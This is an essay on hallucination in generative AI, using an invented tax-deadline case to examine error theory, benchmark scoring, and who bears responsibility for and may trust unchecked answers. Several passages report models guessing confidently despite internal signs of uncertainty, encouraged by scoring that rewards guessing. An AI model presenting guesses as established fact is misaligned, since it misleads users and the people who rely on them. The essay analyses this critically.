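# Responsibility and trust for plausible but unverified outputs of generative models

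## Why can a fluent answer from a generative model be false?

Generative models are computer systems trained on large amounts of existing material to produce new text, images or other content on request. The best known are language models, which work mainly with text and power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these assistants medical, legal and financial questions, and the answers read well and are often right. In most cases, though, no person or reliable process has checked the answer against evidence before it reaches the reader. Such an answer is an unverified output, whether it is true or false. The term "hallucination" is narrower and means a plausible output, presented as fact, that is false or not supported by its sources.

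Whether to trust unverified outputs, and who should be responsible for the harm when a false one misleads somebody, are questions for philosophers, psychologists and courts as much as for engineers. They are hard to discuss without some idea of how these errors arise and how often current models make them.

### The deadline case

Suppose an accountant for a small company uses an AI assistant that a software firm sells to accounting practices. The firm pays the developer of the underlying language model for access to it. The accountant asks when the client's annual tax return is due, and the assistant confidently answers 31 October. The real deadline is 30 September. The accountant passes on the October date without checking it, the client files in mid-October, and the tax authority charges the client a penalty.

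The case is invented, but its arrangement of four parties is common. The developer trained the model, and the deployer, here the software firm, offers it in a product. The user is the accountant, and the affected person is the client, who never saw the assistant's answer but bears the consequences.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a large network of numerical weights. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the text in a very large collection of documents. During post-training, the developer adjusts them further so that the model follows instructions, answers questions and makes fewer mistakes.

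The software splits the accountant's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the reply reads "The return is due on" and a date has to follow. Many current models first write out intermediate reasoning, which can help them correct some errors, but they produce that reasoning in the same way. Unless the product includes a search tool, no step checks the date against information from the tax authority.

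The training documents contain many sentences about things being due on dates, so the model has plenty of examples of the grammar and businesslike tone. They may contain the filing date for this particular kind of company only a few times, or only in last year's version. A wrong date fits the sentence as well as the right one, and the finished sentence doesn't show how much evidence the model had for the date it gave. A reader who takes good prose as a sign of knowledge is therefore judging the answer by its wording, which the model gets right almost every time.

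*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025), gives examples of specific but false answers. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, three popular chatbots gave three different titles, each with a university and a year, and every title and year was wrong. A model can also answer incorrectly when the question contains all the information it needs. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials.

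Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language at all, whatever its architecture. A common explanation is that the model writes one word at a time and can reach a point where no accurate continuation is possible. They think this is mostly irrelevant, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

### Uncertainty, calibration and abstention

The accountant's question could be uncertain in two ways. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information can reduce it. The tax authority publishes the 30 September deadline, so any uncertainty that arises because the training documents rarely mentioned it is epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from ambiguity in the matter itself, and more information would not remove it. If the accountant had asked whether next autumn's weather will be bad enough for the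 authority to extend its deadline, no document could have settled the question. Uncertainty can also look aleatoric when a follow-up question would resolve it, for example when the question has several right answers because the accountant forgot to mention the client's company type.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If an assistant gives a hundred deadlines with 90% confidence each and about ninety are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration describes the whole batch, so even a perfectly calibrated assistant would give about ten false dates in that hundred, and the accountant may have received one of them. In the deadline case, the assistant gave the date without stating any degree of confidence, so the accountant did not even have the 90% to go on.

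Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. An assistant that replied "I am not certain of this date, please check with the tax authority" would have spared the client the penalty. It would also have been less useful whenever the date it withheld was right, so how often an assistant should abstain depends on how harmful an error is compared with a missing answer.

### Why pretraining leaves errors

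Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors even when every training document is true. They compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a finished statement is valid. A model that wrote only valid statements would have implicitly made this judgment for every statement it might have written. Writing only valid statements is therefore at least as hard as judging whether statements are valid.

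To make this exact, they divide all plausible strings of text into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A base model (a model after pretraining only) gives every string a probability, and its error rate, *err*, is the total probability it gives to strings in E. Then they construct a test. Half of the items come from the training documents and are valid; the other half are random picks from E. The model itself serves as the judge: it accepts a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. If *err_iiv* ("iiv" for "is it valid") is the share of test items on which this judge is wrong, then

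err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and a filing deadline is similar. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the strings the model accepts. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of miscalibration and argue that pretraining makes it small.

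The inequality follows from the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. It can accept errors, and since every string it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, a model whose judge accepts a tenth of all errors puts more than a tenth of its probability on them. Or it can reject valid strings. If rejected strings make up 30% of the training distribution, a calibrated model also gives them about 30% of its probability. Little of that can go to valid strings, because there are few of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so most of it goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake concerns only half of the test. A model that misjudges 10% of the dates in such a test will therefore get at least about 20% of dates wrong when it writes them.

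For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the paper gives a more concrete bound, building on earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. After pretraining, the hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1953 used the number of items seen once to estimate how many remain unseen. If many facts appear only once, many others are probably missing from the data, and a model can't work out a missing birthday from other people's birthdays.

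Tax deadlines are only partly like birthdays. The main deadline for ordinary companies follows a regular pattern and appears on thousands of web pages, so a good model will rarely get it wrong. The result applies better to unusual cases, such as a company's short first accounting year, a rule that changed last spring or a postponement for one region. Accountants are also most likely to ask for help with these cases.

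In the paper's own counterexamples, one model avoids errors by always answering "I don't know" and another by only reciting true documents from memory. Both are bad models of language, and the theorem covers only models that fit the training text well. It therefore does not imply that a finished product must hallucinate, since post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks the fact. The theorem also assumes error-free training data, but real documents contain mistakes and outdated rules, which should push the error rate above the bound.

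### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that post-training reduces hallucinations, and they attribute those that remain to the tests developers use to measure progress. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even an answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while an abstention scores zero. A model therefore does better on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right, as does a student in a multiple-choice exam without negative marking. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses will rank above one that admits uncertainty.

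Taking points away for errors changes this. Suppose an error costs t/(1−t) points, for some threshold t between 0 and 1. An answer with confidence c then has the expected score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is larger than t. With t = 0.75 each error costs 3 points. An answer at 60% confidence now scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it is better to abstain. At 75% the expected score is zero, and at 90% it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. The examiner can choose t to suit the stakes. For filing deadlines it ought to be high, since looking up a date takes the accountant a minute and a wrong one costs the client money.

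Kalai and colleagues conclude that a few extra hallucination tests will not help much while the main tests keep penalizing uncertainty, and that the field should change how the tests that dominate the leaderboards are scored. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, has since revised its widely quoted Intelligence Index. The October version gives 5% of the weight to avoiding hallucinations on a knowledge test and 10% to accuracy on the same test. The other 85% comes from tests of coding, science, office work and difficult exam questions. A developer who wants to climb this ranking now has a modest reason to make a model abstain.

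The incentive argument about grading would be stronger with evidence that models have some internal sign of their own uncertainty and answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They gave ten small open models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "I don't know". The gap between the scores distinguished the two kinds of question fairly well. When one question of each kind was picked at random, the gap was larger for the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the opening of an answer still scored higher, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. Nguyen and colleagues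 also found that components in the networks' earlier layers build up a tendency to answer, which later components counteract too weakly.

These models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems probably have. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or were missing a crucial passage, whereas the accountant's question has an answer that the model may not have learned. Still, something similar seems to occur in much larger models. When Anthropic assessed its Claude Opus 5 model, it reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

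### How often current models are wrong

The most useful public figures for the deadline case come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions are drawn from authoritative academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business, with taxation among the sub-topics. The questions are deliberately hard, so error rates are well above those for everyday questions. A language-model agent wrote the test questions, and the October 2026 version corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong.

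The test has three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than abstaining or answering in part. A hallucination rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for abstaining. Each wrong answer loses one point, which corresponds to t = 0.5 in the formula above, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

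Scores on this test have risen quickly. In November 2025 the best model had a net score of 4.8, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a score of 44. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new set. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), scores 67 on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, with 79% of answers correct.

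A score of 67 with 79% correct implies that Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, so roughly one in eight of the answers it gave was false. By contrast, two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, have a hallucination rate of 4%, which means that when they lack the right answer, they almost always give no answer.

The net score can hide this difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, answered 67.2% of the older questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the rest. That makes about 24 wrong answers per hundred questions and a net score of 43. A cautious model that got only 46 in a hundred right, but had the 4% hallucination rate of the two Gemini models, would give about 2 wrong answers and have practically the same net score. The last column of the table gives the net score if each wrong answer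 loses 3 points, the penalty for a threshold of 75%.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partial or no answer (%) | Net score | False answers among those given | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (older questions) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 | 26% | −4 |
| Cautious model (imagined) | 46 | 2 | 52 | 44 | 4% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer questions) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 13% | 43 |

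An accountant with no time to check would do much better with the cautious model than with Fable 5.1, even though the cautious model leaves more than half of these questions without a full answer. An accountant who checks every date anyway would prefer the model that gives the right date more often. Fable 5.2 gives so many more correct answers that it scores slightly higher than the cautious model even with the heavier penalty. At a threshold of 90%, where an error loses 9 points, it would fall far behind again.

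A low hallucination rate alone is not enough reason to choose a model. A program that refused every question would score 0%, and the lowest rate on the September leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. However, a model can become more cautious without knowing less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

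Developers also publish their own figures, which are harder to interpret. In August 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) system card reported that, on a set of medical, legal and financial prompts, an updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced for paying ChatGPT users. Another language model with web access graded the answers, and OpenAI warned that the prompts were deliberately hard and that the error rates do not reflect ordinary use. In September, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's stated hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within the day. The figure for its predecessor had also dropped, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 51% for the same model, but its figure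 leaves out every question the model got right. The two rates are therefore hardly comparable, and the accountant cannot use either to estimate how likely a given deadline is to be wrong.

All the AA-Omniscience figures measure what Artificial Analysis calls embedded knowledge, meaning what a model can answer without looking anything up. Many assistants can now search the web. The software adds the pages it finds to the model's input, so the reply can draw on the tax authority's current notice rather than on what little the model retained from an old one. This directly addresses epistemic uncertainty and should help a great deal with a published deadline.

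Search also introduces its own errors. A model needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programming question about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol), where a model that expands the letters wrongly will look for the wrong thing. For the accountant's question, a search could return last year's page or the rule for a different type of company, and the model could copy a real date that doesn't apply. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis also covers models with search. If the results are unclear, the model must still either guess or abstain. Search does help the accountant if the assistant links to the page the date came from, because the accountant may then see within seconds that the page is about the wrong year.

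## Does anyone stand behind what a model says?

If the accountant had asked a colleague about the deadline and been told "31 October", the accountant could have gone back to the colleague about any error. An assertion is a statement whose speaker takes responsibility for its truth. As Green and Michel explain in *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), someone who asserts that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania can be accused of error if it isn't, and of something more serious if they were lying or had nothing to support the claim.

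Listeners also expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, give reasons for it, not contradict it a moment later, and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported, as Williams and Bayne (2024) note in *Chatting with Bots*. They think advanced chatbots do all of this impressively well, though far from perfectly. When the accountant comes back with the penalty notice, the assistant will probably apologize and supply the right date. A colleague's apology would acknowledge that the accountant had a claim on the colleague. Whether the assistant's apology acknowledges anything depends on whether its first answer was an assertion and, if it was, who made that assertion.

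People's complaints about chatbots suggest that they take some outputs as assertions. Williams and Bayne point out that nobody worries about false sentences in a short story a chatbot wrote on request. The worry about hallucination presupposes that some other outputs present things as facts. Philosophers disagree about what else an assertion requires. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) sort the theories into four families, which define assertions by the norms that govern them, their effects, their causes or the commitments that come with them. The accountant's complaint mainly concerns norms and commitments, because these determine whom a listener may hold to an answer.

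### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for what people say when they don't care whether it is true, as long as it makes the right impression, such as a student bluffing about a book they haven't read. A liar, by contrast, cares what the truth is, in order to hide it. In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT's text is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They distinguish soft bullshit, which is produced without concern for its truth, from hard bullshit, which is also intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing.

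For the soft kind, they argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they must come from its design, and its designers built it to continue a text in a convincing, humanlike way. Their argument for the hard kind is more tentative. If a function can count as an intention, then a program whose function is to imitate a conversational partner intends to pass for something with beliefs and an agenda of its own.

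The three restated their case for a general audience in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They call a chatbot's true sentences bullshit as well as its false ones, because it produces both in the same way. They contrast this with Macbeth, who hallucinates a dagger with eyesight that normally works. They also worry that people who treat the program as an agent will shift blame away from its users and programmers.

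One objection is that only something capable of caring can be faulted for indifference. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* treats the label "bullshit" as a category mistake for this reason. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, notes that philosophers' several rival definitions of bullshit, such as speaking without adequate evidence or with too little concern for the audience, all assume that a bullshitter has mental states. Hicks, Humphries and Slater partly anticipated this objection. They concede that a rock doesn't care about truth either, but note that it doesn't produce text that looks like a claim.

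That reply covers rocks but not a railway station's departure board. The board cares about nothing and produces text that looks like a claim, yet nobody calls its output bullshit, because its times come from a system that tracks the trains. Passengers need some process to tie the board's words to the facts. With a model, developers can change that process through training.

The second half of the argument for soft bullshit assumes that developers aim only at convincing text. This describes pretraining well, but in post-training developers also reward correct answers. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) accept in *AI assertion* that a model fine-tuned for correctness, or for keeping to its sources, may have the function of describing the world. There is also some evidence from inside the models. Williams and Bayne report that Marks and Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models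 that tracked whether an input statement was true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reject this more favourable view. They argue that a model draws true and false continuations from the same distribution, with no internal difference between them, and that additions such as search make it "more convincing rather than more knowing". The first claim is hard to reconcile with Marks and Tegmark's result, or with the internal signals of answerability that Nguyen and colleagues measured. The second is too sweeping. If an assistant copies a date from the tax authority's current page, its answer depends on that page much as the departure board depends on the trains. But they do have a point, because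 an accountant who sees only the finished sentence can't tell whether the assistant did that.

The charge of indifference therefore applies to some models more than others. The two Google models that rarely guess are less like the bluffing student than GPT-6 Astra, which guesses far more often. Although training for accuracy or abstention doesn't make a model care about anything, it makes the model's indifference matter less to someone who only wants the date.

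In the deadline case, the bullshit thesis implies that the assistant neither lied to the accountant nor told the accountant anything in earnest, so its apology is more text of the same kind. If anyone owes the accountant something, the people who offered a text generator as a source of tax dates do. They owe an explanation for presenting the product that way, rather than a retraction of the claim about October. The accountant also bears some of the blame. Hicks, Humphries and Slater regard a person who uses a chatbot's text without caring whether it is true as a bullshitter in the ordinary human sense, and although the accountant did care, it was not enough to prompt a check of the date.

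### Being held to an answer

Butlin and Viebahn argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it. The second requirement follows from their view of assertion as a social practice with norms, in which people who break the norms face sanctions. Models that have only been pretrained fail the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but they fail the second.

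A sanction here is mostly a loss of credibility. Williams and Bayne set out three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn attach to it:

1. The listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do so.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, since people can notice that one assistant is less reliable than another. Some may meet the second, because developers use human ratings of answers to adjust a model's later behaviour. Butlin and Viebahn think that current models fail the third. To explain why that condition matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer meets the first two conditions but has no interests, and it seems odd to say that it asserts the temperature or that anyone has punished it.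 Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings.

The accountant can press such a button too, since many assistants let users mark an answer as bad, and the developer may use these marks to train the next version. Nothing bad happens to the assistant as a result. On this account, it has asserted nothing and owes no apology, and its corrected date is like the thermometer's new reading. The people at the software firm do have something to lose, because customers may cancel their subscriptions.

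Williams and Bayne object that Butlin and Viebahn draw the line too sharply. A toddler asked about the day may answer "zoo!". The child may only partly understand the word and has little grasp of what other people know, and losing credibility is not bad for a young child in any robust sense. Even so, the answer resembles an older sibling's telling of the same story, and the child can learn from correction. Williams and Bayne call such speech proto-assertion. They place chatbots in this category too, though with a different mix of strengths. A chatbot probably understands the norms of assertion much better than a toddler does, but its ability to reason about other people's minds was still brittle in the studies they cite, which date from 2024 or earlier.

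Proto-assertion describes current models better than a plain yes or no. But the self-calibrating thermometer meets as many of the three conditions as a chatbot, so Williams and Bayne have to distinguish the two by the other things a chatbot can do, such as explaining or withdrawing an answer. The category also gives the accountant little help. Adults who get wrong information from a toddler ask a parent instead of holding the toddler to it, and the accountant would likewise have to look for a person responsible for the model's answer.

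Cappelen and Dever go further than Williams and Bayne. They suspect that existing theories of assertion fit humans too closely, and that philosophers could abstract from the human features to reach a notion of saying that applies to machines. Williams and Bayne think this is unlikely to succeed, because it would require someone to develop the more abstract theory and show that it is better than the existing ones, and Cappelen and Dever do neither.

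### Respect for the listener

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a verdict similar to Butlin and Viebahn's from a different starting point, the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity. A good answer is informative, true, relevant and clear because the speaker is trying to help with what the listener wants to find out. Almotahari calls the attitude behind this discursive respect. A speaker who has it gives proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation when deciding what to say, and acts on that. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

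1. Nobody can be a cooperative speaker without discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect, so they are incapable of cooperative speech.
3. To assert something is to use an ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertions do, and this ability includes being able to cooperate.
4. Present-day language models therefore cannot assert.

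The second step needs the most support, and Almotahari supports it with a test. In a joint project, respect calls for respect in return, because otherwise one partner is taking advantage of the other's efforts. I owe you an apology or an explanation if I walk away while you are in the middle of a sentence, but I owe a chatbot nothing if I close the browser tab while it is still answering. If the chatbot had respected me as a partner in the conversation, I would have owed it the same respect. Some people feel they ought to be polite to chatbots, but Almotahari compares this to the discomfort some players feel when a video game rewards them for hurting a virtual dog, even though they know the dog isn't real.

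Almotahari accepts the objection that a sufficiently accurate model passes on knowledge whether or not it respects anyone, but compares this to learning the time from a clock, or to the signals by which macaques inform one another. A person can learn from a reliable signal without anyone having given their word. Young children can hardly be cooperative speakers in Grice's demanding sense, but Almotahari accepts that they assert things in the everyday sense. The argument concerns a narrower, technical sense of assertion.

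The weak point is the test itself. Suppose the assistant had asked what type of company the client was before giving a date. Outwardly, it would have taken the accountant's goal into account and acted on it, but the accountant could still have closed the tab without offending anyone. Almotahari answers that a state counts as respect, or as a machine equivalent of it, only if it can place the other party under an obligation. On this account, that requires a kind of vulnerability, such as being able to feel slighted. The model then fails the test because nothing can hurt it, however well it responds to what the accountant needs. This is close to Butlin and Viebahn's third condition, and both arguments would fail, as Almotahari acknowledges, if a model turned out to have the relevant sort of wellbeing.

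A clock that runs slow needs repair, but it doesn't owe its owner an apology. If the assistant is like the clock, it doesn't owe the accountant an apology either, though somebody may owe the accountant a correction. Almotahari's argument doesn't establish who should make that correction.

### Speaking on someone else's behalf

Almotahari also discusses an example from the philosophers Freiman and Miller. If an airport employee's announcement over the loudspeaker is an assertion, why isn't the same announcement an assertion when a computer makes it? A simple answer is that the airport makes the assertion both times, which doesn't require the computer to have respect or interests. A proxy assertion is one that somebody makes through another speaker. Green and Michel's example is a speaker who announces that the city council approves money for a bus station. The council is the one approving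 the money, since the speaker has no power to approve anything alone and may even have voted against the plan.

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied this idea to machines, using the example of software that writes driving directions. Such a program can describe the route from Amsterdam to Irkutsk in sentences that no person has ever considered, so it is in some sense their author. Yet Nickel finds it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for what it asserts or promises. He divides the author's role between the machine, which supplies the content and form of the words, and a person or company, which takes responsibility for them. He compares this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy wholemeal flour. Lisa chooses the brand and talks to the shopkeeper, but Bart has to answer if someone asks why the family bought that flour.

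The division also explains how machine speech can be dishonest. Nickel imagines a coffee chain that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The directions are insincere, and the insincerity belongs to the engineers. By this standard the accountant's assistant was sincere, since nobody designed it to get the date wrong.

Proxy accounts differ on who the principal is, meaning the person or body the proxy speaks for. Green and Michel identify the principal as the machine's human creators, which in the deadline case would mean the model's developer. Nickel identifies it as whoever deploys the machine, which is the software firm. The firm seems the better candidate because it sells the assistant to accounting practices for questions like this one, while the developer sells access to a model that other companies use for very different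 purposes. If the firm is the principal, it told the accountant "31 October" and owes an apology and a correction.

Williams and Bayne raise two problems for proxy accounts. First, someone who uses a general-purpose chatbot often has no clear principal to turn to. The company behind it has not seen the answer and may never have adopted a policy of endorsing whatever the chatbot produces. The second problem, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, rests on a distinction between two kinds of proxy. Somebody who reads out a script only conveys the principal's statement. Somebody with more freedom, such as a spokesperson, makes their own assertions about what the principal thinks, and listeners can hold the spokesperson to those. The assistant had no script with a date in it. But if it is like a spokesperson, it needs the capacities to make assertions of its own, and a proxy account seemed necessary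 because it lacked them.

This dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because an organization can commit itself in advance to statements it has not thought of. If an airline lets software quote fares, customers have good reason to hold it to the quoted fare, even though no employee had that number in mind. Nickel warns that a company selling air tickets might disown agreements its system made after missing a price rise, by arguing that they did not reflect the company's intentions. He proposes that law and convention decide in advance whom a machine speaks for. Courts have started to do so, and one in Munich has treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own statements.

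The remaining objection is that a proxy needs a principal who has accepted the role or had it imposed by law. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. They also warn against the opposite mistake of holding individuals to claims they never made. The accountant should therefore want to know, before relying on the assistant, whether the software firm will answer for the dates the assistant gives. If the firm's terms disclaim every answer while its advertising promises dependable ones, it is unclear whether anybody has accepted responsibility.

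### Commitments owed to one listener

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that no company can fully take over a chatbot's commitments. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to owe an answer although nobody meets the conditions for blame. The usual examples are accidents with self-driving cars. Löhr thinks speech creates a different kind of gap, because a speaker makes commitments to a particular listener, whereas a careless driver has to answer to the whole community. In one of his examples, someone who tells a listener whether a bank is open on Sunday owes that listener a true statement and a good reason for making it, but normally owes neither to the rest of the town.

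Löhr tests proxy accounts on an imagined future version of Amazon's Alexa, which controls the devices in a home and keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, the proxy account works, because Amazon made the contract and should apologize. But suppose Alexa says the sun is shining when it isn't, or agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't. Amazon's technician finds no defect and explains that the device is still learning. Löhr thinks it would be wrong to resent Amazon for that particular utterance, since the company could neither predict nor control it. The owner still has a complaint, and it seems to apply only to Alexa.

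Critics of responsibility gaps reply that some of these events are accidents that nobody needs to answer for. Löhr thinks this reply doesn't work for speech. We can describe a car crash without implying that anyone made a commitment, but we can only describe what Alexa did by saying that it stated, agreed or promised something, and these words imply commitments. Either the machine doesn't really speak and we lack the language to describe what it does, or we have to widen our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots. Löhr prefers the second option.

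In the deadline case, this means the assistant itself owes the accountant the correction and the apology. It can supply the words for both, but it cannot pay the penalty or worry about it, so a wider notion of responsibility would have to explain what the accountant gains by holding the assistant responsible.

Löhr's case against the company has two weaknesses. His examples depend on a device that keeps learning after the sale, but the accountant's assistant uses a model whose weights the developer set before release, and the software firm could have tested it on a list of filing dates. More importantly, Löhr excuses Amazon because it lacked control and foresight, which are conditions for blame. The commitments that come with an assertion don't depend on control or foresight. If I tell you that a bank is open on Sundays, relying on its website, and the website is wrong, I am hardly to blame,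 but I still owe you a correction. A software firm can likewise owe a correction for a wrong date that it could not have foreseen.

The option Löhr rejects also has defenders. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a model's words have no meaning, because speakers' intentions are needed to fix what words mean on a given occasion. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which users pretend that a character is speaking to them. On this view, the apology would be part of the make-believe but the penalty would not. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator.

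If we deny that machines speak, we can still describe what they do as verbal signalling, Green and Michel's term for a simpler kind of communication. A tree frog's bright skin signals that the frog is poisonous, and a harmless mutant with the same colours gives a false signal without asserting anything. In the same way, a system designed to convey the information in its sentences signals that information. The accountant can therefore tell the software firm that the assistant signalled the wrong date and ask for a correction.

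Löhr's point that speech commitments have a direction still helps with the fourth party in the case, the client. The client never saw the assistant's answer, so any commitment that came with it was not made to the client. The client got the October date from the accountant, who has beliefs, interests and a professional reputation to lose, so the accountant's statement was an assertion by any of these standards. The accountant therefore owes the client an apology and a correction, whether or not anybody owes the accountant the same.

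## When is it reasonable to rely on an answer nobody has checked?

Before the penalty notice arrived, the accountant could either use the October date or take the time to look it up. People often face this choice with other sources, and nobody thinks them careless for reading a clock or following a stranger's directions without checking. Reliance means acting or forming a belief on the assumption that something is correct. It is warranted when the person has adequate grounds for it, whether or not the output turns out to be true. An accountant who happened to get the right date could still have had no grounds for relying on it.

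### Trust and reliance

People say they trust their friends, their cars and their chatbots. Most philosophers use the word more narrowly, to mean reliance plus some further element, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust. Much of the debate about that element goes back to 1986, when Annette Baier proposed in *Trust and Antitrust* that it is dependence on another person's good will.

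We can also rely on people's habits or fears. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular routine as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them, but he wouldn't have let them down or betrayed them. We can keep relying on people even after we stop trusting them. If somebody has poisoned food in the only local shop, customers may stop trusting other shoppers and rely instead on those shoppers' fear of the new security guards.

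Baier adds that reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. As far as anyone knows, a language model has neither good nor ill will towards the people who use it, so they should expect indifference. Baier's example of asking strangers for directions in a foreign city is close to the deadline case. We trust them to direct us properly or to tell us if they don't know the way. An assistant that guesses will sometimes direct us properly, but it won't tell us when it doesn't know.

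Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, used this distinction to argue against a European Commission expert group's proposal that people should be able to trust AI itself as well as the organizations behind it. Ryan compares three accounts of trust. All three involve confidence that the other party will do something, a belief that it is competent to do it, and vulnerability if it doesn't. The rational account requires only these and treats trust as a prediction. The affective account adds that the other party acts out of good will. The normative account adds instead that the other party acts because it ought to, and that it is a fitting target of blame if it fails.

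AI can meet the rational account of trust, but Ryan thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust. Suppose a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but few people would say that they trust him. AI fails the affective account because it has no feelings and so cannot be moved by knowing that somebody is counting on it. It fails the normative account because it cannot bear responsibility for what it does. Ryan wrote about systems built for limited tasks. Current language models are far more general, but generality alone does not give them feelings or make them able to bear responsibility.

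Ryan's worry is partly practical, because calling a system trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. eBay customers, for instance, rely on the website's algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraud. Other accounts also hold that we can properly trust companies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who held that we can trust only things with wills but counted firms and government bodies among them. The accountant can therefore rely on the assistant and trust the software firm.

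### Could a machine be trustworthy all the same?

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think accounts like these are too closely modelled on human psychology. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They argue that machines have obligations because they have functions, just as a heart ought to pump blood and a knife ought to cut, although neither has a will.

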